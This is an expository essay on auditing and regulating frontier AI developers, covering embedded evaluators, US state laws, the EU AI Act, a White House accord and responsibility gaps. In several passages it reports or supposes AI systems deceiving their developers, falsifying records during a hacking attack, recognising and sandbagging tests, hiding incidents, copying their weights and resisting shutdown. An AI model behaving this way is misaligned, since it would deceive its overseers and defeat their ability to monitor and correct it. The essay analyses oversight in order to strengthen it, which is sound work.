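Financial auditing offers the best-known warning about auditors who depend on the companies they check. Enron, an energy-trading company, used partnerships to keep large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, approved those accounts year after year.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other services, so an auditor who upset Enron's managers risked losing more than the audit fee. Andersen had staff working permanently in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's finance executives had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

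Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the company, and in 2002 a jury convicted the audit firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors now hires and oversees a listed company's auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. The auditor can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and the lead partner must step down from the audit after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

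Even after these reforms, the company still pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. They also want an AI version of the oversight board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### No agreed rules to audit against

These reforms would transfer fairly easily to AI, but nobody has written an AI equivalent of the accounting standards behind them. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave a partnership out of its accounts only if outside investors had supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. One partnership, Chewco, didn't meet this test, so investigators could show that Enron's accounts were wrong and that Andersen should have objected. There is no similar limit on how likely an AI system can be to deceive its overseers, and no agreed way to measure that likelihood.

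Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. For similar reasons, Sharkey and colleagues think pure compliance audits don't yet suit much of AI safety, and use "audit" to include open-ended assessments of risk.

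An AI auditor can check matters of record almost as firmly as an accountant can. These include whether the company ran the tests it described and whether the people who approved a release saw the unfavourable results. But whether the model is safe enough to release is a judgement, and two competent auditors could disagree about it without either making a mistake. A developer could therefore choose the more lenient auditor, and nobody could show that the auditor had broken a rule.

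Cotra thinks people can't develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. Auditors contribute much more to developing standards if they publish their evidence and not just a verdict, because other researchers can then criticise their methods, and the better methods may eventually become standards.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier AI developer to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic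 grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to do embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic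 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic's equipment and a workspace in its offices.

Accenture is an odd choice given the Enron story. It began as Andersen Consulting, Arthur Andersen's sister firm, though it had separated from the auditors before Enron collapsed and had no part in those audits. A more serious problem is that part of Accenture's business is helping companies and governments adopt AI. It could lose work if it found a leading model unsafe, much as Andersen could have lost its consulting fees if it had audited Enron harshly.

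METR has fewer commercial ties. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, and a company could withdraw both.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The comparison is only partly right.

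| | Auditor of a listed US company | US bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | Independent directors | The government | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The company | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees | METR raises its own money, but gets free use of models |
| Who limits what it sees? | The law and auditing standards | The law | Anthropic, under an agreement |
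| Who can send it away? | Independent directors | Nobody at the bank | Anthropic |
| Who controls publication? | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must publish it | The supervisor, which keeps most findings confidential | METR controls its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact evidence |

A bank supervisor can order a bank to change, though it tells the public little about what it has found. METR has no such power over Anthropic, but it can tell the public a good deal. If Anthropic rejected a serious warning, METR could only say so publicly. That might be enough while the company cares about its reputation for safety, but the pressure to ignore or remove an evaluator would be greatest when the danger was large and the model very profitable.

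In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and its shared offices host some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. This is a good case against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against giving it access, since an evaluator without authority can still find things that outsiders would have missed.

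### Capture, redaction and a shortage of experts

Chiodo expects embedded auditors to find it hard to criticise a company where they have a desk, go to staff drinks and have made friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article.

Banking offers some evidence that familiarity can make auditors reluctant to challenge a company. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded her colleagues before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. On the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, a senior supervisor described one of Goldman's deals as "legal but shady", and his team seemed reluctant to press the bank about it. The New York Fed rejected the claim that it had been too deferential. If familiarity can affect government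 supervisors, whom a bank can't send away, it could certainly affect auditors who work at an AI company's invitation.

The main reply is that auditors who stay outside see too little. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it is moving into embedded work, but the argument is sound. Chiodo's own demand for access to people also makes it hard to keep auditors at a distance. It seems better to let them in and rotate them, with a waiting period before any of them can take a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in either direction.

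Redaction is a harder problem. Anthropic keeps the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei has promised that the company won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

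METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an early example of how this works. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers, but it did not try the models itself. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

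Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the text disclosed every omission that was important to the conclusions, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The October assessment was different because it concerned the company's most valuable secret, how to improve AI quickly. That is also the evidence people would most want to see if a developer were close to building a superintelligence. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is fair, since publishing the details might speed them up. One possible compromise, which Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3, is to give the full report to a public body that can inspect the audit. The public would then have to trust that body instead of the company or an auditor the company had chosen.

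There may also be too few people qualified to do audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because any role without one will go unaudited. Six METR staff can't meet that standard, and AI companies compete for the same experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in subcontractors who specialize in fields such as biology or computer security. The money from Accenture and Anthropic may pay for training more people, but probably not before much more capable models arrive.

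A model might easily identify embedded evaluators who use company accounts, and adding more experts wouldn't solve that problem. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors would presumably need both tests and samples of real work, since the samples can still uncover problems that the tests missed.

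### What a sound assessment would need

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. To avoid that, assessors would have to examine the most consequential sources of risk and the harms that affect people most. Whether they can depends on who sets the scope of the assessment. A developer that asks an auditor to check only its chatbot's filters may get an honest and favourable report, then show it to customers who take it as approval of the whole company.

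Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the same point about scope and adds that a firm shouldn't audit safeguards it helped design. She wants assessors to use defined criteria, disclose their commercial relationships before they start and submit their work to independent review. Her firm sells AI assessments and might gain from such rules, but accountants had to accept similar ones after Enron. The White House accord of September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires.

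CDT cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools as an example of what can go wrong. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers can decide for themselves that theirs doesn't. A developer that could decide which of its own models were dangerous enough to audit could avoid audits in the same way.

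## What do laws and pledges now require?

No American law yet requires frontier developers to admit outside safety auditors, though Illinois will from 2028. Three states and the European Union have imposed other duties on the companies that train the largest models, while the US federal government has mostly asked for pledges.

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote to match California's law more closely. Illinois then passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers many other kinds of AI too.

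| Law | Training computation that brings a model in | When the duties start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
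| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In California, a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fines.

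The American fines are very small. For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, California's maximum fine for one violation is about 13 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to SB 53 cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier maximum would have been about two hours of revenue.

### Assessing risk

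SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

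A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer doesn't have to assess what a president might lawfully order its model to do, including some steps a leader could take to concentrate power using AI.

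Under SB 53, companies write their own safety rules, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to halt training when a test score passes 60%.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this flexibility on the grounds that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be useless, and that the companies have much of the expertise. The law therefore first makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can use. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be.

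Published promises at least give outsiders something to check. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

Large developers must also assess the danger from models they use only internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the schedule. The summaries are confidential in all three states, so the public will learn little about these internal models, which may be the ones that matter most.

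The EU requires similar work from the developer of any model with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of models above the 10^25 threshold. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds and keep the model secure. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives more detail and names four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but has to show in another way that it does.

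### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

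All three also use the same four-part definition of an incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

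The state said the attack on Hugging Face fell below this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). About 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, but nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The clause about deception looks like the closest fit, since agents had falsified some records, but it has two further conditions. The Assembly's analysis shows that late changes to the bill had limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

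This is a serious flaw, because near misses warn of danger without causing serious harm. An American airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of a fire in flight, even if the crew puts it out and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, a developer could lose control of a model, regain it an hour later and not have to report it, as long as nobody was hurt.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The new laws in New York and Illinois won't help much as they stand, because they copied the definition. However, the New York office that will run the RAISE Act can add reporting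 requirements by regulation.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more types of incident and requires faster reporting. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside system), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued the company over what he called deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Bonta didn't need a report from OpenAI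 to learn of the attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both chosen to publish what happened, but a reporting duty is most useful when a company would rather not disclose an incident.

### Admitting auditors

SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but the company can still use them very little. Illinois went further and became the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to verification.

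From January 1, 2028, the Illinois act requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, though the company can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict her notes. The company must publish a redacted version of her report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state is also entitled only to a redacted version.

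The audit checks whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. A finding of full compliance is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because the framework itself could be too weak to prevent a disaster.

Other states are working out who may audit AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. One calls for a state agency to develop audit standards, and the other bars anyone not on a state register from auditing AI. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licences for auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

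The EU's Code requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a developer that refuses access. No American regulator has a comparable power over frontier models.

The federal government has instead asked for voluntary access to models. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government their most advanced models 30 days before release, but a company that refuses faces no penalty. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models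 the order covers.

Thirty days of government testing could reveal a lot, particularly about hacking, the order's main concern. But like other tests just before release, it could come too late for a model the company already uses internally.

### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people who know that a company's public account is false. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she sues over her dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

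Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds falsified test results while repairing a server may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the law. Late amendments removed contractors from the AI law's protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that these amendments also weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

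Illinois has copied most of California's rules. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Since August 2, 2026, a general EU directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. It can also protect somebody who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act. California's SB 53 doesn't include journalists among the people an employee can safely tell.

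### Naming someone who answers

From January 2027, large developers in New York and Illinois must file a statement with the state listing their addresses, main owners and three contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The contacts must receive questions from officials, a job that a junior lawyer could do. In Illinois, auditors must also assess whether the company has given senior staff real authority over safety. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a general-purpose model in the EU.

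None of these laws makes an executive personally vouch for a model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to sign its accounts, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company pays the fine, and the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Having the chief executive sign each risk assessment would add almost no expense and would give that person a strong reason to read it.

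### Stopping

No state has a frontier AI law that directly requires a developer to stop because its model is dangerous. New York came close with the original RAISE Act, which banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), doesn't contain that ban, but it does forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement.

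SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so a company can create a duty to stop by writing one into its framework. But it can also rewrite the framework before that duty applies, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. California's lawsuit may be more powerful, because courts can order a defendant to end a public nuisance.

The EU has the clearest power over AI models. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But this power applies to the European market, so a company could probably keep running a model that it used only in its own data centre in California.

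At the federal level, the June order prohibits agencies from imposing licences or advance approval on AI products.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force in early December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which lists SpaceX instead of xAI as a signatory.

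| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Plan by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees all of this | The companies "aim" to hold a review meeting by January 31, 2027 |

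The accord has no enforcer and no penalty, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Speed is the best argument for such a pledge. The companies should have auditors about three months after signing, a year before Illinois requires any. A pledge is also easier to revise than a law, which matters while nobody agrees on how to audit a model. Amodei makes a broader case for voluntary action in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers, and that its rivals soon copy the practice. When recruits choose Anthropic over another company because of such a practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He claims that a few of these messages almost always make other companies more interested in the practice.

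Reputation can do this for practices that cost little. A company is less likely to delay a model worth billions for the sake of its reputation while a rival releases its own, and this is when a voluntary pledge is weakest. The accord also covers only its signatories, which do not include Amazon, Microsoft or the Chinese developers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how the signatories disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks thought the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

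The accord has limited legal effect. If a large developer publicly claimed to have these controls but didn't, California could fine it for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that openly abandoned the accord would not risk this fine.

### Proposals in Congress

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A bipartisan bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

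In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace frontier development. The first three resemble existing state laws or voluntary schemes. The other two would restrict how fast companies build, which no current American law does. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. The company leads the field and might benefit from rules that hold back its competitors, though that doesn't make the proposal bad.

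His principles are still an outline, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Both the Act and the proposal from Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

A federal law could also weaken the existing duties. The White House has been urging Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with something like the accord, developers would have fewer binding duties than now.

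A federal mandate for audits wouldn't settle how to do them, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats as an open problem.

### Inside the companies

No American regulator has to approve a model, so the company decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board can halt a release. OpenAI confirmed this power in a 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, while it was converting its business into a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's published policy has given the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors.

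A board's legal power may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

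This is evidence that internal checks can stop a release, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. But the decision came after a summer of damaging publicity, and outsiders can't tell how bad a model's results must be before OpenAI holds it back. Basu also cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking started.

Some staff decided they could do more by leaving. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening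 its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies.

Whistleblower laws do little for people who resign publicly to warn that their industry is reckless. Such a general warning may not describe the "specific and substantial danger" that SB 53 requires, and a public resignation isn't a report to the attorney general. Resignations can draw attention to a problem that no official channel would have accepted, but they also remove the people most likely to notice the company's next problem, which is a good reason to doubt Bengio's advice.

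### If the system outmatched its overseers

Most of these duties begin only when somebody notices a problem. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If a superintelligence hid the incident, the 15 days would never start, and the developer would not have broken the reporting rule. A framework's danger thresholds usually depend on tests, and a system that recognised the tests could deliberately score below the thresholds. An Illinois auditor might then truthfully certify that the developer had followed its framework.

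Duties about people's conduct would hold up better. If an executive received a worrying assessment and published a reassuring one, a colleague could report it however clever the model was. A colleague could also report a company that ignored its own rules or hired an auditor with a financial interest in it. These duties would keep the company honest about what it knew, but it would not know much of what the system was doing.

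Regulators can also measure some things without understanding a model, such as how much computing power a company uses, which is the basis of the 10^26 threshold. The threshold is crude because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it. Speed limits like those Amodei proposes would be easier to enforce against a superintelligence if they restricted computing power rather than scores on tests the system might manipulate.

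SB 53 and the accord let a company keep running a model until somebody finds a problem. A licensing rule like the one for new drugs would require the company to keep the model switched off until it had shown good evidence of safety. If overseers couldn't judge whether a superintelligence was safe, it would therefore keep running under the current rules but stay off under licensing. Licensing would also hold back safe systems, and officials might give in to pressure or accept bad evidence. It would have to apply before anyone switched the system on, because a regulator might not be able to withdraw the licence of a superintelligence that resisted being shut down.

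## Who is responsible for what it does?

Even if a developer complied with every law described in the previous section, its system might still hurt somebody, and nobody might be to blame.

### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. A driver isn't to blame for a crash if her brakes fail without warning, but she is if she ignored a warning light for a month.

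The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave both conditions unmet. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves and writes a manual. The maker is at fault if the machine departs from the manual, and the user is at fault for ignoring it. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to whatever it encounters, so Matthias thought its makers could not, even in principle, predict what it would do, and that it would be unfair to blame them. He considered it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society would have to live with a responsibility gap.

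Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, which would be a war crime if a pilot did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The commander ordered the mission but not this attack. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to answer for deaths like these, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

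Most of today's language models don't match Matthias's description exactly, since the developer usually freezes the weights before release. But nobody wrote the behaviour those weights produce, so the developer still can't predict much of it.

### Many hands

The responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands, in which several people each contributed a little to a harm. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The software had bugs. The manufacturer had removed mechanical safety devices found in earlier models, and it was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Operators had also got used to dismissing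 the machine's frequent error messages.

With the Therac-25, an investigator with enough time could work out what each person did wrong and how much it mattered. In a true responsibility gap, a complete record would show that everyone had behaved reasonably. Organisations have an incentive to describe a case of many hands as a gap, because a gap excuses them.

### Blame for taking a risk

The most common reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee the particular harm. Someone who fires a rifle into a wood for fun can be to blame for hitting a person she didn't know was there. The developer in the section on testing, whose payment agent had passed 3,000 trials, couldn't say which later payments would go wrong, but it accepted the risk that thousands of them would when it released the agent.

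This answers much of Matthias's argument, because the makers he describes know they are selling an unpredictable machine. The reply is even stronger in one respect for a superintelligence, since a developer that defends itself by claiming nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour also admits to switching on an unpredictable system.

But some risks are reasonable. Doctors prescribe drugs that they know will kill a very small number of patients, and nobody blames them if they chose the drug carefully. If a developer tested a superintelligence for a year, brought in outsiders and got excellent results, but the system had faked them all, the developer might not be to blame for missing the deception. That excuse gets weaker as evidence grows that models recognise tests. If a government had also licensed the system with wide public support, a great many people would have taken the risk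 together, and the problem of many hands would return.

### Deciding in advance who answers

Institutions can also decide in advance who will be responsible if something goes wrong. A navy captain has to answer for a collision that happens while she is asleep, because she accepted that duty when she took command.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues develop a version of this for AI agents. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, drafting replies and declining unimportant requests. The agent would save her no time if she approved every message, but she would notice some harms too late if she looked only at overall patterns. They propose that she write a "normative agenda" beforehand, setting out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects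 what it did and revises the agenda.

Suppose the agent passes a student's confidential complaint to the colleague it was about, even though its agenda was sensible. Under what Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, the head of the group owes the student an explanation even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They also use the agenda to work out where responsibility lies, which depends on whether the rules were bad, something went wrong in translating them for the agent, the agent broke them, or the head inspected its work carelessly.

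Answerability without fault closes part of the gap, since the student gets an explanation from someone who can't use the machine's unpredictability as an excuse. With a superintelligence, though, that person could explain her own decisions, such as why she used the system and what limits she set, but probably not why the system acted as it did. Her agenda would also have to cover actions that nobody had thought of. Baum and colleagues discuss the objection that an agenda might give people an illusion of control.

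### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that Matthias and Sparrow have too narrow an idea of responsibility. Besides blaming and punishing, people demand explanations, insist on changes and withdraw their trust, and Tigard thinks they can direct some of these responses at the technology itself. Peter Königs, who is more cautious, argues in a 2022 article that nobody has explained clearly when responsibility gaps occur or why they would be so bad.

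Tigard is right that people have many useful responses besides blame, but most responses to a machine depend on somebody being able to change it or stop using it, and a superintelligence might not allow that. Königs asks why responsibility gaps matter. That is a good question about a lift that strands its passengers, because society tolerates plenty of accidents with nobody to blame, but it is easier to answer for a superintelligence. If its makers expected to escape blame for anything they hadn't foreseen, they would have less reason to look for dangers before switching it on.

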